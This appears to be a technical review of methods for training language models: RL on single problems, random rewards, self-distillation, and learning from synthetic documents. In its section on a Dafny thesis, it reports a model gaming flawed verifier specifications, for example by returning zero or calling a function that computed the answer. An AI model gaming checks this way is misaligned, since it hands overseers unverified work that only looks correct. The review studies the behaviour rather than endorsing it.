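Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tried the same approach outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one problem combining biology, chemistry and physics, which was to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength it would take to separate the two strands of a short piece of DNA. The run lasted 140 batches, each with 128 copies of the problem and 16 attempts at each copy, for a total of about 287,000 attempts. The model's average across tests in many subjects rose from 6.4% to 30.8%. Training on about 8,000 mathematics problems instead raised it to 19.5%, and training on a selected set of 1,389 raised it to 25.0%.

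The comparison favors the single problem in two ways. Stronger models wrote the problem and agreed on its answer, so training on it involved more outside help than the count of one problem suggests. Both larger sets consisted entirely of mathematics, and in mathematics the single problem gave almost no advantage: the model trained on it scored 38.3%, against 37.2% and 38.0% for those trained on the larger sets.

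Much of the gain probably came from learning how to respond to a question at all. Before training, the model scored 5.1% in biology, where most test questions were multiple-choice and random guessing would have done better. Putting one mathematics example in the prompt, with no training, raised that score to as much as 40.3% and the overall average to as much as 19.4%, about the same as training on the 8,000 problems.

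### Gains from random marks

Some models improve even without marks that show whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues removed the marks and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the bonus for varied output. In 20 batches, its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%, nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on the best single problem. Its average on the six tests rose less, from 17.6% to 25.0%.

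They also kept the marks but changed the answer key for the sail problem. When the key was an answer the model never produced, every attempt failed and the score reached 64.4%. When the key was 4, a wrong answer that the model could guess and learn to repeat, the score reached only 57.0%. Rewarding a wrong answer therefore did more harm than giving no useful marks.

Part of the explanation is that the model learns to format its answers properly. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from training on some single problems to this, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set. Better formatting raises the score quickly without making the model any better at mathematics, and it may also have helped the Gemma models in their first round of fine-tuning.

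The best-known experiment, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2025), assigned marks at random. Random marks raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true marks, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

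On average, random marks should push the model in no particular direction, because every kind of attempt is equally likely to earn a 1. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the score rises anyway:

- Clipping may turn random pushes into a consistent one. The limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to lay out its reasoning as program code, a habit that goes with better answers.
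- The model may have seen the test during pretraining. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random marks make the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.
- Stronger models may gain in general. Some researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and they find gains from random marks in models outside the Qwen family as well.

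*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping limits and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that a change to the prompt alone, leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box, can substantially change Qwen-Math's baseline score.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters during training. The experimenters gave an OLMo-2 model strings of random tokens in place of problems and marked its output by coin toss. After 500 updates, the results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction apparently drew out useful behavior, and the random updates then reinforced some of it.

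For anyone measuring learning speed, the lesson is to run the same training with random marks as a control. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment, true marks added only 7.7 points to what random marks achieved. Crediting all 29.1 points to feedback on correctness would make learning from marks look almost four times as fast. (The subtraction is only a rough guide, since true marks might have produced some of the same changes in a different way.)

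Newer tests help too. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem. It produced the correct final answer for 58% of MATH-500 but for none of AIME 2025. They also retested several published models under the same conditions. One model with a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 scored 30.9%, though a few models did better than reported. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and chance and sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points.

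### How scores rise with computing

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how scores grow as training continues. (One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.) They found that the score on problems kept out of training follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

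Here C is the computing spent so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made half of its total gain at C_mid, three-quarters at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid, so each further step toward the ceiling takes much more computing than the last.

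The curve separates how fast a method learns from how well it can eventually perform, which a single score mixes together. Khatri and colleagues found that many popular adjustments, such as rescaling the advantages or reordering the problems, mainly affect speed. Other choices change the ceiling, so a method that leads early in a run can end up behind. Their recommended combination, ScaleRL, followed the curve closely enough for them to predict the later part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its earlier part.

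Uninformative groups probably cause some of the flattening. As a model improves, it gets every answer right in more groups, and problems it never solves still contribute nothing. But the curve describes stable runs on a fixed kind of problem, and smaller runs often follow it less closely.

Tan's thesis is a good example because it details the resources used and what went wrong. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier mathematically checks whether a program meets a written specification. Tan used 618 training problems and 265 test problems, with eight attempts at each training problem. A program earned 1 if it passed the verifier and 0.1 if it only compiled. The run used eight GPUs and made an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier, about 320 per training problem.

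The average reward on the test problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 updates. By update 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on training problems had risen to 0.752, a sign of overfitting. The verifier worked correctly, but some specifications were flawed, so even the peak overstated what the model had learned. One problem asked for a calculation about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Other specifications included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

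Tan then removed problems with weak or revealing specifications and trained on 919 of the rest. This time the test reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247 after 120 updates, then fell to 0.097 by the end. The cleaner problems measured skill more accurately, but the model rarely solved them, so fewer groups contained both right and wrong attempts.

A third run did better, raising the share of test problems solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. It can't be compared directly with the second, because Tan switched to a model with 30 billion weights and allowed it up to four attempts per problem, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. The model made little use of those messages. In a sample of 90 successful test runs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt.

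Much of the early progress in the third run again came from the model learning to write well-formed responses. At the start, about 70% of the model's responses to test problems failed because they were not in the required data format, and by the end only 1% or 2% did. The share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that passed the verifier rose only from 1% or 2% to about 10%.

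## Self-distillation with token-by-token feedback

GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number, even when the verifier also produces an error message that identifies the faulty line. On-policy self-distillation uses this kind of text, or a worked solution, to give the model feedback on every token it wrote. Three papers proposed versions of it in January 2026.

### How one model plays both parts

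The method uses one model as both student and teacher, which at the start differ only in their prompts. The student's prompt contains the problem, and the teacher's prompt adds helpful information, such as a correct solution, an error message or a successful attempt. The student writes an answer. The training software then runs that answer through the model with the teacher's prompt and records the probabilities the teacher would give to each possible next token. This is much faster than generating a second answer, because the teacher doesn't write anything. The update then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

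The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up the differences between the two over the whole answer:

L = Σₜ D( P_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) ‖ P_student(· | x, y_<t) )

Here x is the problem, c is the extra information and y_<t is the student's answer up to token t. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums over every possible next token v:

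KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student) = Σᵥ P_teacher(v) × ln( P_teacher(v) / P_student(v) )

The loss is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and large when the teacher gives high probability to a token that the student gives low probability. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher's output stop depending on its extra information.

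*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote "return list(range(1, n + 1))" and received the feedback "Don't include n." Python's range stops before its second number, so the mistake is the "+ 1". The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and "+ 1" is counted as one token.

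| Answer so far | Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return list( | range | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| return list(range(1, n | + 1 | 90% | 20% | −1.50 |
| return list(range(1, n | ) | 10% | 80% | +2.08 |

The teacher and student agree at the first position, so nothing changes there. At the second, the divergence is 0.2 × (−1.50) + 0.8 × 2.08, or about 1.36, and the update makes "+ 1" less likely and the closing bracket more likely. GRPO could only penalize every token of this failed answer equally, including the correct ones. In the real experiment, the teacher also disagreed with the student at only a few tokens, and it found the mistake without access to a corrected program.

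### SDPO compared with GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It samples a group of attempts, as GRPO does. For a failed attempt, the teacher's prompt contains the error message. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the prompt also includes that attempt as a sample solution.

On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised it to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The experiment separated training from testing by test case rather than by problem, and a random half of the test cases provided the feedback during training. The result is therefore better evidence of how fast a model masters a given set of problems than of how well it does on new ones.

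The richer information and the token-level detail both helped. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's feedback over each attempt, so that every token got the same feedback, the model still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin than with token-by-token feedback. After 60 updates, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both.

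They also trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct on undergraduate questions in four sciences and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose the right software command for a request. Attempts at these tasks were marked only right or wrong, so successful attempts were the teacher's only extra information. The table shows the best test score within one hour and within five hours of training on four GPUs.

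| Task and model | Start | GRPO, 1 hour | SDPO, 1 hour | GRPO, 5 hours | SDPO, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Olmo3-7B | 22.8% | 39.7% | 68.0% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| Biology, Olmo3-7B | 16.2% | 35.6% | 48.0% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Biology, Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 35.1% | 50.6% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| Tool use, Olmo3-7B | 39.3% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

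In its most favorable case, training the Olmo model on chemistry, SDPO reached GRPO's five-hour score in 50 minutes, six times as fast. Over all ten combinations of model and task, SDPO finished a little over three points ahead on average, and the Olmo chemistry run accounts for about 70% of that lead. GRPO finished ahead in the three combinations at the bottom of the table, although SDPO had led in all of them after an hour. Some of that early lead may come from SDPO making one update per batch of attempts, while GRPO made four, rather than from the teacher. A GRPO run with one update per batch reached 49.8% in biology within an hour on both models, about the same as SDPO.

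SDPO's answers were also shorter, on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model used 5,549, wrote "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong.

Because it learns from error messages, SDPO can also make progress on a problem before solving it once, which GRPO cannot. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained it on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases. Sampling from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. SDPO reached a 22% success rate with about a third as many attempts as either. (They had left out problems that no method solved, so all three rates are higher than they would be on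 a random selection of very hard problems.)

The method depends on how well the model uses the extra text. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

### Where the extra information comes from

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a full reference solution to each mathematics problem. Their method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), made one attempt per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens. Their GRPO runs made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, which is up to about 125 times as much text.

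OPSD raised the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average on three mathematics competitions from 37.1% to 42.5% in 100 updates, while GRPO's best score in 500 updates was 37.7%. With the larger models, OPSD's advantage was mostly that it used fewer tokens. GRPO's best score was higher than OPSD's score after 100 updates, by 1.3 points at 4 billion weights and 0.6 at 8 billion. OPSD was ahead only when its own best score was used, and then by less than a point.

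Reference solutions are expensive to collect, and two later methods replace them with the model's own attempts. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) adds a self-distillation loss to GRPO. Its method, SSOPD, shows the teacher the shortest correct attempt from each problem's group and corrects the opening of the longest wrong one. The loss has a weight proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts. This weight is largest for groups in which half the attempts are correct and zero for groups in which all or none are, so the model still learns nothing from the latter.

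*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removed the answer key. In its method, U-OPSD, the model makes eight attempts at a problem. If at least half agree on an answer, the longest of those attempts becomes the teacher's solution, and training corrects the attempts that disagree. On a sample of training problems, the majority answer was right 86.7% of the time.

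All three papers trained on the same set of problems and tested on the same three competitions. This table gives the averages for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Each trained score is the best from its run, except possibly the SSOPD score, since Tan and Hong don't say whether theirs is.

| Method | What the teacher sees | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
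|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | Reference solution | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| SSOPD | Correct attempt from the group | 61.8% | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| U-OPSD | Attempt with the majority answer | 62.4% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

The gains are all between 2.9 and 3.8 points, too close to rank the methods. Tan and Hong probably took their comparison figures from Zhao and colleagues, since the two sets match to the decimal. The source of information seems to matter more for the smallest model, which gained 1.2 points from SSOPD and 6.3 from OPSD at its best.

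U-OPSD did best with thinking mode off, raising Qwen3-8B's score on five mathematics tests from 43.6% to 54.3%, compared with 52.0% for OPSD and 45.4% for GRPO. Using the majority answer to mark attempts right or wrong left the score at 43.5%. So the attempts that reach the majority answer are far more useful as text for the teacher than as a source of marks. When Li and colleagues gave the teacher only the majority answer, without the working, the model ended up worse than before training.

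### What happens to older skills

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills in turn: tool use, science questions and medical questions. Each training problem came with an expert's response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copied these responses, and its score on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. In self-distillation, the teacher's prompt included the expert's response and the student wrote its own response. The model kept its earlier skills while learning new ones, and it kept most of its general abilities on six standard tests.

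This is likely because self-distillation requires smaller changes to the model. An expert's response may contain wording that the model would almost never produce, so training the model to copy it changes many probabilities unrelated to the skill. A teacher that is shown the response still writes much like the original model. On the tool-use task, the teacher gave the right command every time, compared with 42% of the time without the response. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the model trained by copying. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which imitation pushes the probability of old correct solutions toward zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation preserves the ability to produce them.

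Earlier studies had found that on-policy reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than imitation, but the difference can be small. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench and then tested it on other skills, where it had averaged 43.5% before training. The average fell to 42.4% with SDPO, 41.8% with GRPO and 41.4% with fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written. This order is as expected, but GRPO beat imitation by only 0.4 points.

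Self-distillation can also preserve a model's long reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that came without reasoning. Training the model to copy these answers shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses only to about 4,200 tokens.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write its own answers. Its benefits also depend on model size. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better for one with 7 billion and seven points better for one with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to train a model that answers directly to reason before answering, since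 the teacher stays close to what the model already does.

### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

A teacher model that has been given the solution has little need to express doubt, and a student trained to match it may stop checking its own work. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress phrases that express doubt during reasoning. In their short survey *A Brief Overview* (2026), Cui, Li and Li write that, as a result, models do better on problems like those in training and worse on others. Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that such gains often fail to carry over to new problems.

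*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the effect of removing expressions of doubt more directly. The experimenters had each model write 800 correct solutions with such phrases suppressed, then fine-tuned it on them without a teacher. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7% (four problems to two) and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3% (five to one). Removing these phrases plausibly hurts accuracy, but the counts are too small to estimate by how much. SDPO's short chemistry answers show that cutting "Wait" and "Hmm" can be harmless, at least on questions that don't need much backtracking.

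Training can also break down after an early peak. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) reports this for self-distillation in diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of from left to right. The paper notes that RLVR has the same problem.

### Whether the solution or the prompt produces the gain

Adding a solution to the teacher's prompt reveals the answer and also changes how the model writes. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, August 2026) separated the two effects by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and telling it that the solution was not a hint for the current one.

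The model improved at least as much. Averaged over the three competitions, with thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B rose from 20.4% to 31.1% with the right solution and to 41.4% with an unrelated one. Further experiments with Qwen3-4B varied what the teacher saw:

| Teacher's extra information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 18.7% |
| Solution to the same problem | 23.1% |
| Solutions to varying other problems | 26.1% |
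| One algebra solution, used throughout | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| Worked physics problems | 15.9% |
| Final answer only | 15.3% |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

Showing the teacher a single algebra example, even a faulty one, worked better than showing it the correct solution to each problem. Much of OPSD's gain on these tests therefore probably comes from a change in how the teacher reasons or lays out its work. The choice of example still matters, since using physics problems or 1 + 1 made the model worse.

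In the last row, the teacher had the same information as the student, so it should have agreed with the student almost everywhere and changed it very little, yet the model nearly stopped solving problems. Something else in the training procedure seems to harm the model, and a good example seems to offset that harm. The differences between rows may therefore not measure the value of the examples alone.

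The large OPSD gain on the 1.7-billion-weight model may also have come partly from the model learning to imitate its own thinking mode. In that setup, the student answered with thinking mode off while the teacher had it on, and Ichihara and colleagues found that the small model improved even when the teacher saw only the problem.

They trained each version only once, on mathematics and with one family of models, so small differences between versions mean little. Their result also may not hold for SDPO, where the feedback concerns a specific mistake. The equivalent test for SDPO would be to give its teacher an error message from another problem.

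### Repairs with evidence behind them

The evidence is clearest for stabilizing the teacher. When SDPO's teacher fully matched the student after every update, errors reinforced themselves, and the best score on LiveCodeBench was only 36.1%. Freezing the teacher raised the score to 48.8%, letting it follow the student slowly gave 49.3%, and anchoring it partly to the original model gave 50.6%.

Capping each token's contribution to the loss also helps. Zhao and colleagues found that the student and teacher often differed most on connecting words, which outweighed the mathematical tokens in the loss. The cap kept their smallest model from collapsing. Swapping the student and teacher in the KL formula given earlier made results worse. After 50 updates, the same model scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 with the swap and 43.9% without it. In U-OPSD, the swap caused a collapse in which the model repeated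 phrases until it ran out of tokens.

Smaller changes fix specific problems. Students sometimes learned to begin with "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no such text, and Shenfeld and colleagues stopped this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. Hübotter and colleagues got better results when the teacher's prompt didn't repeat the student's failed attempt (48.3% against 44.5%). Mixing SDPO's feedback with GRPO's also improved their results for a very small model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested several rules for training only on selected tokens, using models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and found none that helped consistently.

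A more ambitious repair trains the teacher as well. In October 2026, Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, pointed out that a teacher with the solution may take shortcuts that the student can't follow. They worked out what a teacher would have to do for its feedback to raise the student's own success rate. One such teacher satisfies:

P_teacher(a) ∝ P_student(a) × exp( A(a) / β )

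Here A(a) is how much better the student does on average after choosing token a than after its usual choice, and β sets how far the teacher may depart from the student. The teacher doesn't raise the probability of a step that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer, because the student does no better after taking it.

Nobody can calculate A exactly, so their method, JOLT, approximates this teacher. It rewards the teacher for correct answers and penalizes it for straying from the student, while the student learns from the teacher. On the MATH problems, JOLT matched GRPO's accuracy with one-thirteenth as many generated tokens, and with 6.5 times fewer tokens when counting all those processed in training. A version that also grades the student's answers as right or wrong scored 4.2 points higher than GRPO on MATH, 3.0 higher on LiveCodeBench and 9.9 higher on AppWorld, a test in which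 the model operates simulated apps. The mathematical argument assumes a fixed student, but in JOLT, training either the teacher or the student changes the weights they share, so the evidence that the full method works is experimental.

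## Learning new facts from self-written study material

Fine-tuning a model only on documents that contain new facts teaches it surprisingly little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Without seeing the passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions about them correctly. After fine-tuning on the relevant passage, it answered 33.5% correctly.

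### Why a few documents teach so little

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a model may need to be trained on a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms before it can recall the fact reliably. Facts about linear algebra appear in many forms across textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and computer code, but a company's internal documents may state each fact only once.

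Yang, Band and colleagues used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly without access to the texts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Fine-tuning on the texts themselves lowered the score, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes. They suspect that heavy training on such narrow material damaged the model's general command of English. The texts also present each fact in too few ways, which leads to problems such as failing to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

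GPT-4-turbo rewrote the articles repeatedly, using three prompts for different reading levels, but scores rose slowly as the paraphrases accumulated. The experiment stopped at 38 million tokens, so it doesn't show what ten times as many would have done.

### How EntiGraph works

EntiGraph, the method that Yang, Band and colleagues propose, varies the content of the new text as well as the wording. A first prompt asks a language model to list the important people, places and concepts in an article. A second prompt contains the article and two or three of these entities, and asks how the entities are related. An article with 30 entities has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triplets, so one article can yield thousands of different texts. The final step is to fine-tune the model on all this text, mixed with some general web text to protect its older abilities.

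The articles' 1.3 million tokens yielded 455 million synthetic tokens, or 350 for each original token. After training on the synthetic text twice, Llama 3 8B scored 56.2% without access to the articles. GPT-4, a much stronger model that had not trained on the synthetic text, scored 51.3%.

Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text raised the score by about the same number of points. The score was still rising at 455 million tokens.

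It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that contains no new facts. Yang, Band and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which training teaches only the relations that a text states outright. If an article connects A with B and B with C, a model trained on it learns those two relations but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph writes the third one down. After t synthetic texts, the share of relations the model has learned is approximately:

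p + C × (1 − Σₖ μ(k) × (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share that the original documents state, and C is the further share that one could deduce from them. The deducible relations fall into groups, where μ(k) is the share in group k and aₖ is the chance that the next text states a given relation from that group.

Suppose there are 100 entities, which makes 9,900 ordered pairs, and each text covers one pair at random. A relation that appears only in texts about its own pair has a 63% chance of appearing within 9,900 texts and an 86% chance within 19,800. A relation that also serves as a step in explaining nine other pairs reaches 63% after only 990 texts. The model therefore learns well-connected facts early, and most of the later texts add no new ones because the remaining facts are obscure and rarely appear. The formula predicts fast growth, then a long logarithmic stretch, then a plateau once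 the texts cover everything that follows from the documents.

Differences in wording probably don't explain EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrasing. In the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) measured what share of eight-token sequences in the synthetic text also occurred in the source articles. The share was 0.24% for EntiGraph and 0.51% for the paraphrases, so both had almost entirely new wording. EntiGraph covers how the facts fit together more systematically than paraphrasing does.

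### Who wrote the text

GPT-4-turbo wrote the 455 million tokens that a much smaller model learned from, so the main EntiGraph result is not an example of learning from self-generated data. Some of the gain could have come from GPT-4-turbo's own knowledge. Yang says the choice was deliberate because the experiment was about how to learn more from scarce documents, and whether a model could do this without text from a stronger model was a separate question.

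The thesis also reports a rerun with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the writer, which is closely related to the model being trained and the same size. With 334 million tokens from this writer, the score was lower than with the same amount from GPT-4-turbo, but it rose at the same rate with each doubling of the text and still passed GPT-4-turbo's 51.3%. A stronger writer improves the score, but most of the method's benefit doesn't seem to depend on having one.

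The synthetic text had relatively few errors. Researchers checked 150 sentences from the GPT-4-turbo corpus by hand. About half were matters of interpretation, and the source articles supported 94% of the rest.

### Writing one document from another

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (SBP) applies a similar idea to pretraining, without an outside source of synthetic text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first searched a pretraining collection for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then trained a model already pretrained on the collection to write the second document of each pair when given the first. This model wrote new documents based on ones drawn from the whole collection, and they trained a new model with 3 billion weights from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

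Their explanation is that related documents share an underlying concept c:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ_c P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

To predict document d₂ from document d₁, the model must infer the concept underlying d₁ and then write something else about it. Ordinary pretraining treats the documents separately and does not include this task.

In the smaller experiment, three models each trained on 200 billion tokens. The first used 10 billion unique real tokens, 20 times each. The SBP model used the same real text 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens once. The third used 200 billion unique real tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

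| Total training tokens | Unique real tokens | Repeated text | SBP | More unique text | Share of the larger gain from SBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 42% |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 48% |

In the larger experiment, the third model had only 482 billion unique tokens, slightly less than ten times as many as the others, because the collection contained no more. All the gains in that experiment were small. The thesis adds a model with 6 billion weights at the smaller scale, where SBP achieved 58% of the gain from more unique text.

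Each final model in the comparison trains on the same number of tokens. This doesn't count the computing used to train the model that writes the synthetic text or to generate that text, so SBP needs fewer real documents but more computing.

SBP's documents are also much less faithful to their sources than EntiGraph's. For example, the model turned a real review of San Diego coffeehouses that criticised Café Lestat's espresso into an article that called the café a stand-out. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. These error rates may be tolerable when the aim is general ability, but SBP would be a poor way to learn the contents of a particular manual.

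### Learning to write better notes

EntiGraph relies on prompts that people designed. SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead trains the model to write notes that will help it learn.

SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications, and the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the notes with LoRA. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the notes that led to the best answers are used to train the model to write better notes. Zweiger and colleagues used ReST-EM for this step after finding GRPO unstable. Each round covered 50 passages, with five sets of notes per passage and three trials of each set, for a total of 750 fine-tuning runs.

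After two rounds, the model answered 974 test questions about 200 new passages. In one version of the test, it learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 together, with five sets of notes per passage.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
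| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's notes in the first column is only about seven questions. The second column better shows the value of the outer loop. In that column, having the model write notes added 8.8 points over training on the passages alone, and using the outer loop to teach it to write better notes added another 2.8. Asking for longer notes also helped, and the outer loop then added a similar amount.

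Zweiger and colleagues also had a small model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before SEAL and 72.5% after. The researchers had selected the eight test puzzles because the model could solve them with good settings, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

The outer loop takes a lot of compute because every set of notes needs its own fine-tuning run and test, which together take 30 to 45 seconds. One round took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The loop also needs questions and answers for every training passage, which most documents don't come with. When the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

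### Moving context into weights

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this forgetting by storing new knowledge in separate weights. Their model has blocks of weights that change at different speeds. Before a fast-changing block is overwritten, the method adds a small set of weights to a slower block and trains only those, using the model's earlier state as the teacher. A second stage, called dreaming, uses a modified version of SEAL to generate more notes and keeps the ones likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones.

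On the SQuAD test, the full method scored 48.9% with one passage and 46.2% with 200, compared with 46.7% and 43.2% in the paper's own run of SEAL. Without dreaming, the scores fell to 35.7% and 36.2%, not far above the untrained model's 31.9%. Most of the gain in factual knowledge therefore still comes from self-written text.

The first stage seems more useful for retention. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of what it had gained, while one with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

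Two other papers use the word "sleep" for extra processing without self-written text. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), Lee, McLeish and colleagues had a model go over recent text several times and store it in temporary "fast weights" before clearing the text from its working memory. Extra passes helped most on problems that needed deeper reasoning.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, kept the text and used the extra passes to refine the model's cache, the stored calculations it uses to predict the next token. With two passes in total, a 1.2-billion-weight model predicted unfamiliar code as well as an ordinary model that had read 2.1 times as much of it. With four passes, it matched an ordinary model that had read 2.39 times as much. Training took roughly twice as much computing with two passes and four times as much with four.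 This November result speeds up in-context learning but adds nothing to the model's long-term weights.

### The price in computing

These methods need few documents because they replace reading with computing. The table shows how much synthetic text the main experiments used.

| Experiment | Original tokens | Synthetic tokens | Synthetic per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and books | 1.3 million | 455 million | 350 |
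| EntiGraph, 8-billion-weight writer | 1.3 million | 334 million | 257 |
| EntiGraph, Coursera lectures | 124,000 | 32 million | 258 |
| Paraphrases of the articles and books | 1.3 million | 38 million | 29 |
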